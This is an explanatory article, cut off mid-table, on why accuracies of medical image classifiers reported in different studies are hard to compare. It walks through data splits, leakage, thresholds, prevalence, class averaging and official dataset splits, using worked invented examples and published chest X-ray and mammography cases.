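# Comparing reported accuracies of medical image classifiers across studies

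## What a reported accuracy depends on

A medical image classifier is a computer program that assigns a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a brain scan, to a category. The category is usually a diagnosis, such as pneumonia present or absent. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A paper that introduces a new classifier often includes a table comparing the classifier's accuracy, the share of images it gets right, with accuracies copied from earlier papers.

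Accuracies reported in different studies often do not measure the same thing, so a table of them may not be a valid ranking. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), a review of more than 50 papers on detecting retinal damage caused by diabetes, found that reported performance varied widely, often because research teams had divided their images, labelled them or set the cut-off for disease differently.

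### Training and testing

Developers start with a collection of images and a label for each one. The reference standard is the method used to determine the correct label. It may be a biopsy, the later course of the illness, a panel of radiologists, or the text of the report a radiologist wrote at the time. Many papers call this "ground truth". Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, advise against that phrase because it suggests that somebody knows the absolute truth, and in medicine the label may be uncertain.

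The developers then divide the collection into a training set, a validation set and a test set, a division called the split. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs on the training set come close to the labels. The developers use the validation set to make choices, such as when to stop training and which version to keep. They use the test set only to score the finished classifier. Varoquaux and Colliot (2023) explain in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models and Their Diagnostic Value* why the choices need their own images. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the best one has picked it partly because it happened to do well on the images used to compare them, so its score on those images is too high.

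Even with three parts, information from the test set can reach training, which researchers call leakage. It happens easily when patients have more than one image. If the developers split the images at random, one X-ray of a patient may land in the training set and another in the test set, and the network can then score well by recognising the patient. A patient-level split puts all images of one patient in the same part. Varoquaux and Colliot want every medical study to split its data this way.

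An internal test uses held-out images from the same source as the training images. An external test uses images from a different source, such as another hospital. Many papers call both tests "validation", a word also used for the images that a model is tuned on. Tejani and colleagues discourage the term as ambiguous.

### Right and wrong calls

A classifier gives each image a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the image looks more like disease. To turn the score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold above which a case counts as positive. In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image that scores 0.6, which is positive at a threshold of 0.5 but negative at 0.7.

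Every test case then falls into one of four cells. Suppose that a test set holds 100 chest X-rays, that 20 of them show pneumonia according to the reference standard, and that a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives these results:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Called negative | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of test cases that have the disease, here 20/100 = 0.20. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier labels positive, here 16/20 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it labels negative, here 72/80 = 0.90. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it labels correctly, here (16 + 72)/100 = 0.88. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.85. With more than two classes, balanced accuracy is the mean of the classes' recalls,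 where a class's recall is the share of its cases that the classifier assigns to it.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random disease-free one, with a tie counted as half. The test set above has 20 diseased and 80 disease-free images, which form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. An AUC of 0.93 would mean that the diseased image scores higher in 1,488 of them, again counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5.

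### One classifier, several scores

A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 at a threshold of 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.88 on a test set of 20 patients with pneumonia and 80 without. If, at a threshold of 0.7, it detects 14 of the 20 pneumonias and correctly rules out pneumonia in 76 of the 80 other patients, its accuracy rises to 0.90, although the network is unchanged and misses two more cases than before. If the threshold stays at 0.5 but half the test images show pneumonia, accuracy falls to 0.85, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. A reader who saw these accuracies in three abstracts might think they came from three classifiers of different quality.

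Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, write this dependence as a formula:

s = S(f, π; D)

Here s is the reported score, f is the trained classifier, D is the dataset, π is the evaluation protocol and S is the procedure that calculates the score. The dataset includes its labels, so the same X-rays with new labels make a different D. In the study, the protocol covers five choices: the data split, how the developers trained a network that had already learned from other images, the threshold, the metric, and calibration, an adjustment meant to let people read the classifier's scores as probabilities. The study counts training as part of the protocol because two papers can name the same network design but train it quite differently, while the headline gives only the name. Protocol choices can change the score considerably. In the study's experiment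 on children's chest X-rays, changing how the threshold was set moved balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average.

### Two invented studies

Consider two studies of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Both are invented, numbers included.

| | Study A (invented) | Study B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Test images | 500 | 400 |
| Images with pneumonia | 50 | 160 |
| Source | One hospital | Another hospital |
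| Split | Random, by image | Patient-level |
| Labels | Report text | Three radiologists |

Study A's classifier made 30 errors in 500 images, and study B's made 32 in 400. Is A the better classifier?

Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives 0.02, but that difference has two parts:

s_A − s_B = [S(f_A, π_A; D_A) − S(f_B, π_A; D_A)] + [S(f_B, π_A; D_A) − S(f_B, π_B; D_B)]

The first bracket compares the two classifiers on study A's images under study A's protocol, which is roughly the comparison the reader wants. The second bracket measures how much classifier B's score changes between the two tests. Both brackets contain S(f_B, π_A; D_A), the score that classifier B would get in study A's test, which neither study reports. The published figures are consistent with a score of 0.90, which would put classifier A ahead by 0.04 in that test, and with a score of 0.96, which would put it behind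 by 0.02.

The gap may have causes other than the classifiers themselves. The tasks may differ even if both studies detect the same disease. For example, it is easier to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs than from heart failure and everything else that appears as a shadow on the lung. The studies may also have split their data differently. Study A assigned images to its training and test sets at random, so if some patients had several X-rays, the same patient could appear in both sets, and this leakage may have raised its reported accuracy.

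Reported accuracy also depends on the make-up of the patients tested, known as the case mix. Pneumonia appears in 10% of study A's test images and 40% of study B's, and the cases may also differ in severity, age and other illnesses. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) warn that researchers can overestimate performance when their patients do not represent the full range of people and symptoms.

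Accuracy also depends on the scanner, exposure settings and processing software, which vary between hospitals. A network may also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease. Varoquaux and Cheplygina mention X-rays of collapsed lungs that already show a chest drain. The drain is a treatment, so a patient still waiting for a diagnosis would not have one. Changing the dataset can alter many of these conditions at once. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* cites a 2023 study by Alwakid and colleagues, who reported near-perfect accuracy on one public collection of retinal photographs and only about 80% on another.

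The labels in study A come from report text and those in study B from three radiologists, and these sources can disagree widely. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), 469 of the 794 positive labels (59%) that annotators assigned from the images were negative in the labels taken from the reports. It is hard to guess whether using report labels raises or lowers study A's accuracy. A wrong label counts a correct prediction as an error, which lowers the score. But a network trained on report labels may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the reports, which would raise its score when it is tested against more report labels.

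Both studies report accuracy, but they may use different thresholds. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because another 500 images from the same hospital would have given study A a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated from the test sample by a method that covers the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 90%, Varoquaux and Colliot put the spread at about 6 percentage points below to 5 above with 100 test images, and about 2 points either way with 1,000. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight large medical imaging contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. In five of them, the noise in the evaluation was larger than the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark.

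### What "better" means

The answer for studies A and B also depends on who is asking. A researcher choosing a method to build on needs to know which method learns better. A hospital buying software wants to know which finished product performs better, and its radiologists want to know which one will work on their own patients. The same classifier may not be best for all three.

To find out which method learns better, researchers have to train each one more than once. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so the same method run twice produces two somewhat different classifiers. Varoquaux and Colliot therefore recommend repeating training and testing many times, with a new split of the data and new random choices on each run, and counting how often one method beats the other. By the convention they describe, a method that wins 75% of the time is a reliable improvement.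 Both methods should also learn from the same training images. If study A's developers had ten times as many images as study B's, B's method could learn better and still produce the weaker classifier.

For a buyer comparing finished products, an advantage from more training images is fair. The products' weights are fixed, and it makes no difference to a patient whether good performance came from a better method or a larger collection of images. The buyer needs a head-to-head study, in which investigators run both products under one protocol on the same test set, made up of images that neither developer used in training. The investigators can then make a paired comparison, checking case by case where one product was right and the other wrong.

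Even if one classifier outperforms another in a fair comparison, it may not do so at a given hospital. Van Calster and colleagues, in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and over time, so we should expect performance to vary too. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, add two more sources of variation: technologists' imaging habits and radiologists' reporting conventions. They propose that each hospital keep a performance profile of its AI tools, much as hospitals keep tables of which antibiotics work against local bacteria. Klontzas and colleagues likewise tell radiologists to test a product on images that match their own protocols and patients, even when it carries the European safety mark.

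Papers do not always state clearly which of these questions they address. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, ask researchers to state whether they are judging a fixed model or a learning algorithm, and for which patients, setting and equipment. They call the difference between the test conditions and the conditions of intended use the "validation gap". They read 90 papers from 2021 on clinical risk models that appeared to include an external test, and only 50 specified what kind of transfer the test was meant to check. For a hospital where 3% of chest X-rays show pneumonia, the gap is wide with either invented study, because the share was 10% in study A and 40% in study B.

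## Put both results on the same task, metric and threshold

Before comparing two accuracies, a reader needs to know what each study counted. That usually means going past the abstract to the methods section and the results tables, and writing down the same items for both studies. Suppose the full papers for studies A and B give these details:

| | Study A (invented) | Study B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
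| Classes | Pneumonia, no pneumonia | Pneumonia, no pneumonia |
| Unit scored | Image | Image |
| Exclusions | None | None |
| Prevalence in the test set | 50/500 = 10% | 160/400 = 40% |
| Metrics reported | Accuracy 0.94, sensitivity 0.60 | Accuracy 0.92, sensitivity 0.90 |
| Averaging over classes | None | None |
| Threshold | 0.5, the software's default | Chosen on validation images |

The classes match here, but often they don't. One study may sort X-rays into bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and normal, while another only separates pneumonia from normal. Mistaking viral for bacterial pneumonia counts as an error only in the three-class task. If the three-class paper includes its confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones, the reader can merge the two kinds of pneumonia and recount the errors, but can't split the two-class results into three classes.

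The unit counted can be an image, a patient or a lesion. If a patient has three tumours and the classifier finds one, its sensitivity for that patient is 1/1 by patient and 1/3 by lesion. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a constructed example with 700 segments of data from 10 participants. Accuracy over the segments was 0.857, but when a vote across each participant's segments decided the answer for that participant, the classifier was right for 7 of the 10. Accuracy was higher by segment because three participants with many segments dominated the count.

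Exclusions matter because the images a study leaves out may be the hard ones. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tested a system that refers uncertain images to a radiologist. At its main setting, it referred 1,557 of 5,000 images (31%). About 95% of the images for which it recommended a needle biopsy showed cancer, but that figure excludes the referred images. Comparing it with the same figure for a classifier that had to classify every image would be unfair.

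### Rebuilding the two-by-two table

With two classes and one threshold, a two-by-two table holds the whole result, and every metric that uses a threshold can be calculated from its four counts. Many papers omit the table but give enough information to rebuild it. In study A, a sensitivity of 0.60 means that the classifier found 30 of the 50 pneumonias. An accuracy of 0.94 means that it classified 470 of the 500 images correctly, so the other 440 correct classifications were of disease-free images. The same steps work for study B.

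| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, called positive | 30 | 144 |
| Pneumonia, called negative | 20 | 16 |
| No pneumonia, called positive | 10 | 16 |
| No pneumonia, called negative | 440 | 224 |
| Sensitivity | 30/50 = 0.600 | 144/160 = 0.900 |
| Specificity | 440/450 = 0.978 | 224/240 = 0.933 |
| Accuracy | 0.940 | 0.920 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.789 | 0.917 |

Balanced accuracy reverses the ranking. Study A's classifier missed 20 of the 50 pneumonias in its test set, which hardly affected its accuracy because 90% of the images were disease-free. A program that called every image negative would score 0.90 for accuracy on the same test set, but 0.50 for balanced accuracy.

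Some papers give precision, the share of positive calls that are correct, in place of specificity. Dividing the number of diseased cases found by the precision gives the number of positive calls, and the rest of the table follows. If a paper doesn't say how many cases had the disease, Baygin and colleagues show how to estimate the prevalence from three other figures:

prevalence = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

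This estimate of prevalence is sensitive to rounding. Study A's rounded accuracy, sensitivity and specificity (0.94, 0.60 and 0.98) are consistent with a prevalence of about 8% to 13%, which is a useful range. Study B's (0.92, 0.90 and 0.93) are consistent with anything from 0 to 67%, because its sensitivity and specificity are so close together.

Rebuilding the table also exposes figures that cannot all be right. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity when all three come from the same table. Subtler conflicts appear only when the rates are converted to whole numbers of cases. In one example constructed by Baygin and colleagues, a test set has 50 diseased and 150 disease-free cases, with a sensitivity of 0.8400, a specificity of 0.9400 and an accuracy of 0.9133. The first two figures mean 42 and 141 correct calls, or 183 out of 200, so the accuracy must be 0.9150 and the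 three figures cannot come from the same table.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) turns this idea into formal tests for 20 common metrics, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes free software that runs them. The user enters the scores, their rounding and a description of the experiment, which is often the user's guess. A failed test means that either the scores or the description is wrong.

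The guess goes wrong most easily with cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into parts called folds and train the classifier several times, testing it on a different fold each time. Papers usually report the average over the folds, which may not fit any single table. When Baygin and colleagues entered a set of fold averages as though they came from one test set, the software flagged the figures as inconsistent, but it accepted the same figures when they were entered as fold averages.

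### Recalculating accuracy at another prevalence

Once sensitivity and specificity are known, a reader can estimate what accuracy each classifier would have at any prevalence:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that accuracy falls as prevalence rises whenever specificity is higher than sensitivity. Both classifiers here have higher specificity than sensitivity, but the gap is much larger for study A's classifier, so its accuracy falls faster.

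| Prevalence | Classifier A | Classifier B | Calling every image negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.966 | 0.932 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.900 |
| 40% | 0.827 | 0.920 | 0.600 |

Classifier A is more accurate than classifier B when prevalence is below about 13%, and less accurate when it is above that. At 3%, the rate at the hospital in the previous section, both are less accurate than a program that never reports pneumonia. Among 1,000 X-rays there, 30 would show pneumonia. Classifier A would find 18 of them and raise about 22 false alarms, and classifier B would find 27 and raise about 65. A has the higher accuracy here because accuracy counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the related objection that using accuracy means assuming the class balance will be the same in use as in the test.

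Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the test set's prevalence because it treats prevalence as 50%. It is therefore better for comparing classifiers across test sets, but a poor guide to the workload in a clinic where disease is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on early oesophageal cancer, warns that a classifier with good balanced accuracy can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

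All of these calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. This is reasonable if only the proportions differ, for example because one team tested every X-ray and another kept all the pneumonia cases and a random tenth of the rest. The assumption fails if the patients differ as well. A referral hospital may see more pneumonia and also more severe pneumonia, which is easier to detect, while its patients without pneumonia may have other lung diseases that resemble it. Baygin and colleagues caution that in real data, the distribution of scores within each class rarely stays the same when prevalence changes. The thyroid study recalculated the share of its system's biopsy recommendations that would be correct at different prevalences, and got 29% at a prevalence of 5% and 95% at 70%, but notes that these figures do not show how the system would perform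 on a different range of cases.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, in which about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for every percentage point of added prevalence. Even at the low end of that range, moving classifier B from 40% to 10% prevalence would raise its specificity by about 3 points. If B's sensitivity held steady, a rise of just over 1 point would cancel A's lead at 10%, so that lead is too small for this method to settle. B's lead at 40% is more secure, because A's sensitivity would have to rise from 0.60 to 0.83, with no loss of specificity, to close it.

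### Averaging over classes

With three or more classes, a single figure has to combine several, and papers do this in different ways. A common metric is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For one class it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of cases of the class that the classifier found, FP the number of other cases that it wrongly put in the class, and FN the number of cases of the class that it missed. Macro averaging calculates F1 for each class and takes the plain mean, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Micro averaging adds up the counts for all classes first and calculates F1 once. When every image belongs to exactly one class, the micro average is the same as accuracy. A weighted average is a mean of the classes' scores in which larger classes count for more.

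Baygin and colleagues give an example of three classes with 800, 150 and 50 cases and F1 scores of 0.944, 0.733 and 0.444. The micro average is 0.890, the weighted average 0.888 and the macro average 0.707, so two papers could report F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.71 for the same predictions. If both papers print the score for each class, the reader can calculate the macro average for each. The macro average depends heavily on the rarest class, and André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that a reliable confidence interval for it requires more test cases.

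F1 can be ambiguous even with two classes, because it ignores correct negative calls. In another constructed example, a classifier finds 40 of 50 diseased cases and wrongly flags 20 of 950 healthy ones. Its F1 is 0.727 if disease is the positive class and 0.984 if health is.

### Thresholds and AUC

Study A's classifier may have missed so many pneumonias because its threshold was too high. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, so the gap between 0.789 and 0.917 may partly reflect how each team set its threshold.

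Baygin and colleagues show how much the rule can matter. They applied five thresholds, each chosen on separate validation data, to one set of simulated scores for 2,000 test cases with a prevalence of 10%. The accuracies below follow from their sensitivities and specificities.

| Rule for the threshold | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.500 | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.93 |
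| Highest sum of sensitivity and specificity | 0.415 | 0.890 | 0.902 | 0.90 |
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 0.780 | 0.963 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity of at least 0.95 | 0.280 | 0.950 | 0.807 | 0.82 |
| Lowest cost, with a missed case costing 20 false alarms | 0.353 | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.87 |

The AUC is identical in all five rows, so it is convenient for comparing studies that use different thresholds. But a classifier with a good AUC can still make poor decisions at the threshold in use. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) reports results for a language model that can read medical images. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model called almost every imaging study abnormal, with a sensitivity of 0.994 and a specificity of 0.108. At a threshold of 0.899, the same scores gave a sensitivity of 0.740 and a specificity of 0.819.

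If both papers print ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold, the reader can compare the classifiers at the same specificity. Study B reports a specificity of 0.933, so the reader can find study A's sensitivity at that specificity on its curve. If it is above 0.90, the sensitivity in study B, A's classifier does better at that specificity.

A paper should also state how its authors chose the threshold and on which images, because choosing it on the test images would inflate the accuracy. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) gives a rule that another team could copy. The threshold is the 20th percentile of the scores of diseased validation images, which gives a sensitivity of 0.80 on those images, and it stays fixed during testing.

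### An experiment on children's chest X-rays

Vangala and colleagues measured several of these effects on one public dataset of children's chest X-rays, each labeled normal or pneumonia, which Kermany and colleagues released in 2018. The original validation set had only 16 images, so the team made a larger one from the training pool, using a patient-level split. After removing exact duplicates, they had 4,420 training images, 770 validation images and 618 test images. They trained nine networks three times each, with different random choices each time. One was a small network trained from scratch, and the other eight were established designs with weights pretrained on other images.

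The paper says that the AUCs of the eight pretrained networks differed by only 0.026 under the same protocol, but its results table shows a difference of 0.081, from 0.893 (EfficientNet-B0) to 0.974 (ViT-B/16). The discrepancy matters because the paper's main argument is that protocol choices, such as the training policy, changed the scores more than the choice of network did. When the team trained the eight networks again with the pretrained weights frozen, so that only the final layer could learn, AUC changed by 0.044 on average. That is more than the 0.026 stated in the paper but only about half of the 0.081 in its table.

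Even so, the training policy changed the ranking. DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.946 under both policies. It ranked second of the eight networks when the weights were frozen but sixth when all the weights could change, because most of the others improved.

The threshold had a larger effect. Moving all nine networks from 0.5 to thresholds chosen on the validation images changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average. The eight pretrained networks spanned 0.100 at the default threshold and 0.060 at the chosen ones, so the threshold could matter about as much as the choice among them. ResNet-18, one of the eight, fell from third place to last. Differences this small may be partly chance, with three runs per network and 618 test images.

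Thresholds chosen on the validation images worked poorly on the test images. ViT-B/16 had the highest AUC, 0.974, but its specificity at the chosen threshold was 0.626, so it labeled more than a third of the normal X-rays as pneumonia. To measure how much these thresholds lowered accuracy, the researchers also chose thresholds using the test labels, which would be invalid in a real evaluation. This raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.787 to 0.870.

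One likely reason is that the released test images differ from the training pool. A classifier trained to tell the two apart reached an AUC of 0.697, and 0.898 on normal X-rays alone. The team then tried to predict the diagnosis from file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. This reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in cross-validation within the training pool, but only 0.496, about the same as guessing, on the official test split. The normal and pneumonia images in the training pool must therefore differ in how they were stored or processed. The experiment shows that a near-perfect score within this training pool is possible without any information about the lungs. It does not prove that the networks used the same clue, since they take pixels as input, not file properties.

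One small dataset is enough to show that changing the threshold or training policy can reorder a ranking. We cannot infer from it how large these effects are for other diseases, or whether they usually matter more than the choice of network. The results are directly relevant, however, to the published rankings in papers that use this dataset.

### A published ranking on the same X-rays

Kundu, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumonia detection in chest X-ray images*, ranked their combination of three networks above five earlier methods on the Kermany dataset. They reported an accuracy of 98.81%, against 90.5% for a method by Liang and colleagues. They pooled the images for five-fold cross-validation. Each test fold held 854 pneumonia images and 316 normal ones, a prevalence of 73%.

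Their table also lists a recall of 98.80%, which the abstract calls sensitivity. This figure is probably the average recall of both classes, weighted by their size, which always equals accuracy. The recall and accuracy columns agree to within 0.02 percentage points in every fold. In the first fold both are 98.63%, but no whole number of images out of 854 gives that percentage, since 842 would give 98.59% and 843 would give 98.71%. The true sensitivity is therefore unknown, and the reader cannot rebuild the two-by-two table from these columns.

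The table gives Liang's method an accuracy of 90.5%, a precision of 89.1% and a recall of 96.7%. *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence* reports that the released test set has 390 pneumonia images and 234 normal ones. Only one set of counts fits those totals and all three figures, with 377 pneumonias found, 13 missed, 46 false alarms and 188 normal X-rays correctly identified. This fit suggests that Liang's team used the released test set. The method's specificity would then be 0.803 and its balanced accuracy 0.885.

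The prevalence in that test set is 62.5%. Other teams have made their own splits. *Efficient pneumonia detection using Vision Transformers on chest X-rays* describes a test set with 330 pneumonia images and 256 normal ones, a prevalence of 56%. A program that called every image pneumonia would have an accuracy of 56%, 62.5% or 73%, depending on which of these three test sets was used.

The accuracy of Liang's method rises from 90.5% to about 92.3% when recalculated at 73% prevalence, assuming that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prevalence therefore explains less than 2 of the 8.3 points between the two methods. Some of the remaining 6.5 points may be due to Kundu's method being better, but the split could also account for much of the gap. Most of the images in Kundu's test folds came from the original training pool, where file properties alone could predict nearly every label.

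## Check how the test images were kept apart from the training images

A test score describes a classifier's performance on new patients only if training used no information about the test images. Study A, the invented study that split its images at random, may not meet this condition. Suppose 300 of its 500 test images came from patients who also had X-rays in the training set, and the classifier got 291 of those right but only 179 of the other 200. Its overall accuracy is still 470/500 = 0.94, but its accuracy on new patients is 179/200 = 0.895, which is lower than study B's 0.92.

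Readers can't detect such a gap from a published accuracy, so they have to find out how the team divided its images. The methods section should describe which split the team used, whether it kept each patient's images together, and when it made any altered copies. Finding duplicates and shortcuts usually requires the image files.

### Official and home-made splits

Some public datasets come with an official split, a list that assigns each image to training or testing. Two teams that use this split test their classifiers on the same images. If one team made its own split, its test images may be easier or harder than the official ones.

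ChestX-ray14 has long had this problem. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released the dataset, which has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings. Papers usually report the AUC averaged over the findings. The official split came out later than the images, so the first teams made their own. Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, tested their networks on five random patient-level splits. When they averaged results over the splits, their best network beat the highest published AUC for two of the 14 findings. When they used the split with the highest AUC for each finding, it beat the published results for five findings. The same network had a mean AUC of 0.822 on the random splits and 0.795 on the official one.

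Gündel, Grbic and colleagues (2018) found a similar drop in *Learning to recognize Abnormalities in Chest X-Rays with Location-Aware Dense Networks*, from a mean AUC of 0.841 on a random split to 0.807 on the official one. Both splits kept each patient's images together, so patient overlap cannot explain the difference. Gündel's team suggests that the cause may be inconsistent labels or the number of X-rays per patient, which is about 9.2 in the official test set and 3.1 in the training set. The two explanations may be connected. Doctors often order a follow-up X-ray to answer one question, such as whether a collapsed lung has recovered, and the report may then leave out other findings. Because the labels come from the reports, patients with many follow-ups probably have more missing labels. The 0.841 was also slightly high for a random split, since the method averaged 0.831 over several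 random patient-level splits.

Differences of this size can change a ranking. In *CLARiTy*, Statheros, Wang and Klein (2025) retrained five published models on the official split because they could not verify that the original papers had used it. The five were MLRFNet, HydraViT, and models by Kufel and colleagues, by Hung-Nguyen, and by Ho and Gwak.

| Model | Published mean AUC | Retrained on the official split | Drop |
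|---|---|---|---|
| MLRFNet | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.052 |
| Kufel and colleagues | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.040 |
| HydraViT | 0.841 | 0.778 | 0.063 |
| Hung-Nguyen | 0.837 | 0.806 | 0.031 |
| Ho and Gwak | 0.810 | 0.753 | 0.057 |

The model ranked fourth by published AUC ranked first after retraining, although the top three were then within 0.005 of each other. Some of the drop may come from the retraining itself, because the original papers did not report every setting and Statheros's team had to choose the missing ones.

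Recent papers on ChestX-ray14 still differ in their splits. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) made its own by generating 50 patient-level splits and keeping the one whose training and test sets had the most similar prevalence of the 14 findings. This selection did not use any classifier's scores, so it did not favour a particular model, but it made the test set more like the training set than a typical random split would. The test set has about 3.5 X-rays per patient, against 9.2 in the official one, so an AUC from this split does not belong in a table of official-split results.

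The description of a split can also be misleading. The methods section of *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a patient-level 80/20 split that the team generated. But the test set has 25,596 images, and the training and validation sets together have 86,524. These are exactly the sizes of the official split, in which the test set holds 23% of the images, so the team probably used the official split. A reader can often tell which split a study used by comparing its image counts with those of the official split.

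The effect is larger on CBIS-DDSM, a collection of 3,103 mammograms with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. Petrini, Shimizu and colleagues (2022) gathered results for two earlier methods in *Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Two-View Mammography*. A method by Shen and colleagues had an AUC of 0.87 on a random split and about 0.75 on the official one. The AUC of a method by Wei and colleagues fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Wei's team attributed the drop to the official test images having come from a different period.

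Petrini's own classifier, which combines two views of each breast, had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.99 on the five folds of a cross-validation and 0.848 on the official split. The team left some benign cases out of the cross-validation and changed the network slightly between the two experiments, so the split may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a reader who compared the 0.848 with Shen's 0.87 would rank Shen's method higher, although it scored almost 0.10 lower than Petrini's on the official split.

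An official split gives every team that follows it the same test images, but it is not necessarily the better test. In the children's chest X-rays discussed earlier, Vangala and colleagues found that the official test images differ from the training pool, while their own training and validation sets were hard to tell apart.

### Splits by image and by patient

A split by image scatters each patient's images at random. If 80% of all images go to training, the chance that a given test image has at least one companion from the same patient in the training set is about

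1 − 0.2^(k − 1)

where k is the number of images the patient has. The chance is 80% for a patient with two images and over 99% for a patient with four. ChestX-ray14 has 3.6 images per patient on average. Statheros and colleagues cite earlier work in which a split by image raised the mean AUC on this dataset by 0.108, against 0.034 for a random split by patient, though the two figures may come from different networks.

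In one recent experiment, the apparent skill of some classifiers came almost entirely from repeated patients. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) combined chest X-rays with health records, and some of its classifiers used only the records. When the researchers split the data by image, about 81% of the test X-rays came from patients who were also in the training set. The record-only classifiers reached an F2 (a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall) of 0.791. A lookup table that searched the training set for an identical record, with no learning, reached 0.788. When the researchers split the same data by patient, the record-only classifiers fell to 0.280, just below the 0.282 from calling every case positive.

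The split also affected which classifier scored highest. Under the split by image, three methods based on decision trees scored between 0.742 and 0.793 while logistic regression scored 0.313, probably because tree-based methods can memorise exact records much more easily. Health records are an extreme case, because a patient's record may be identical from one X-ray to the next, but the image-only classifiers also did better on patients whose images were in the training set.

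Scans that produce many slices per patient carry a similar risk. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy was 94% when they split a set of brain scans by slice and 66% when they split it by person. Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria for credible results. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart MRI, found that published papers with randomly chosen test images usually report accuracies above 95%, while those that split by patient report 60% to 90%. This comparison is less controlled because the papers also differ in their tasks and data.

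Rahman and Bagci (2026), in *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, give the details a reader needs to check the split. Their dataset has 5,300 X-rays of single teeth from 3,243 patients at two clinics that share no patients. They kept all of a patient's images in the same fold, and also split by patient when setting aside the images that determined when to stop training. About 40% of the patients have teeth in more than one class, such as one healthy tooth and one with caries. Recognising the patient would therefore reveal less about the label here than in a set of brain scans where every slice from a patient has the same diagnosis.

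### Altered copies and conflicting labels in retinal photographs

Developers often augment their data by adding rotated, flipped or brightened copies of images. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same image can end up in both the training and test sets.

In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) looked for this problem in studies that used one public collection of 5,318 photographs of the back of the eye. The photographs come from two hospitals in Faridpur, Bangladesh, and are sorted into nine classes, including healthy, glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve) and myopia. Some studies add 17 photographs of a tenth condition. Four earlier studies, by Cheng and colleagues, Sabiri and colleagues, Şevik and Mutlu, and Rieck and colleagues, reported accuracies between 0.773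 and 0.961.

| Study | Classes | Images and order of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 9 | 5,318 photographs augmented to 21,272, then split | 0.961 |
| Sabiri and colleagues | 10 | 5,335 photographs and 16,242 augmented images, order unclear | 0.924 |
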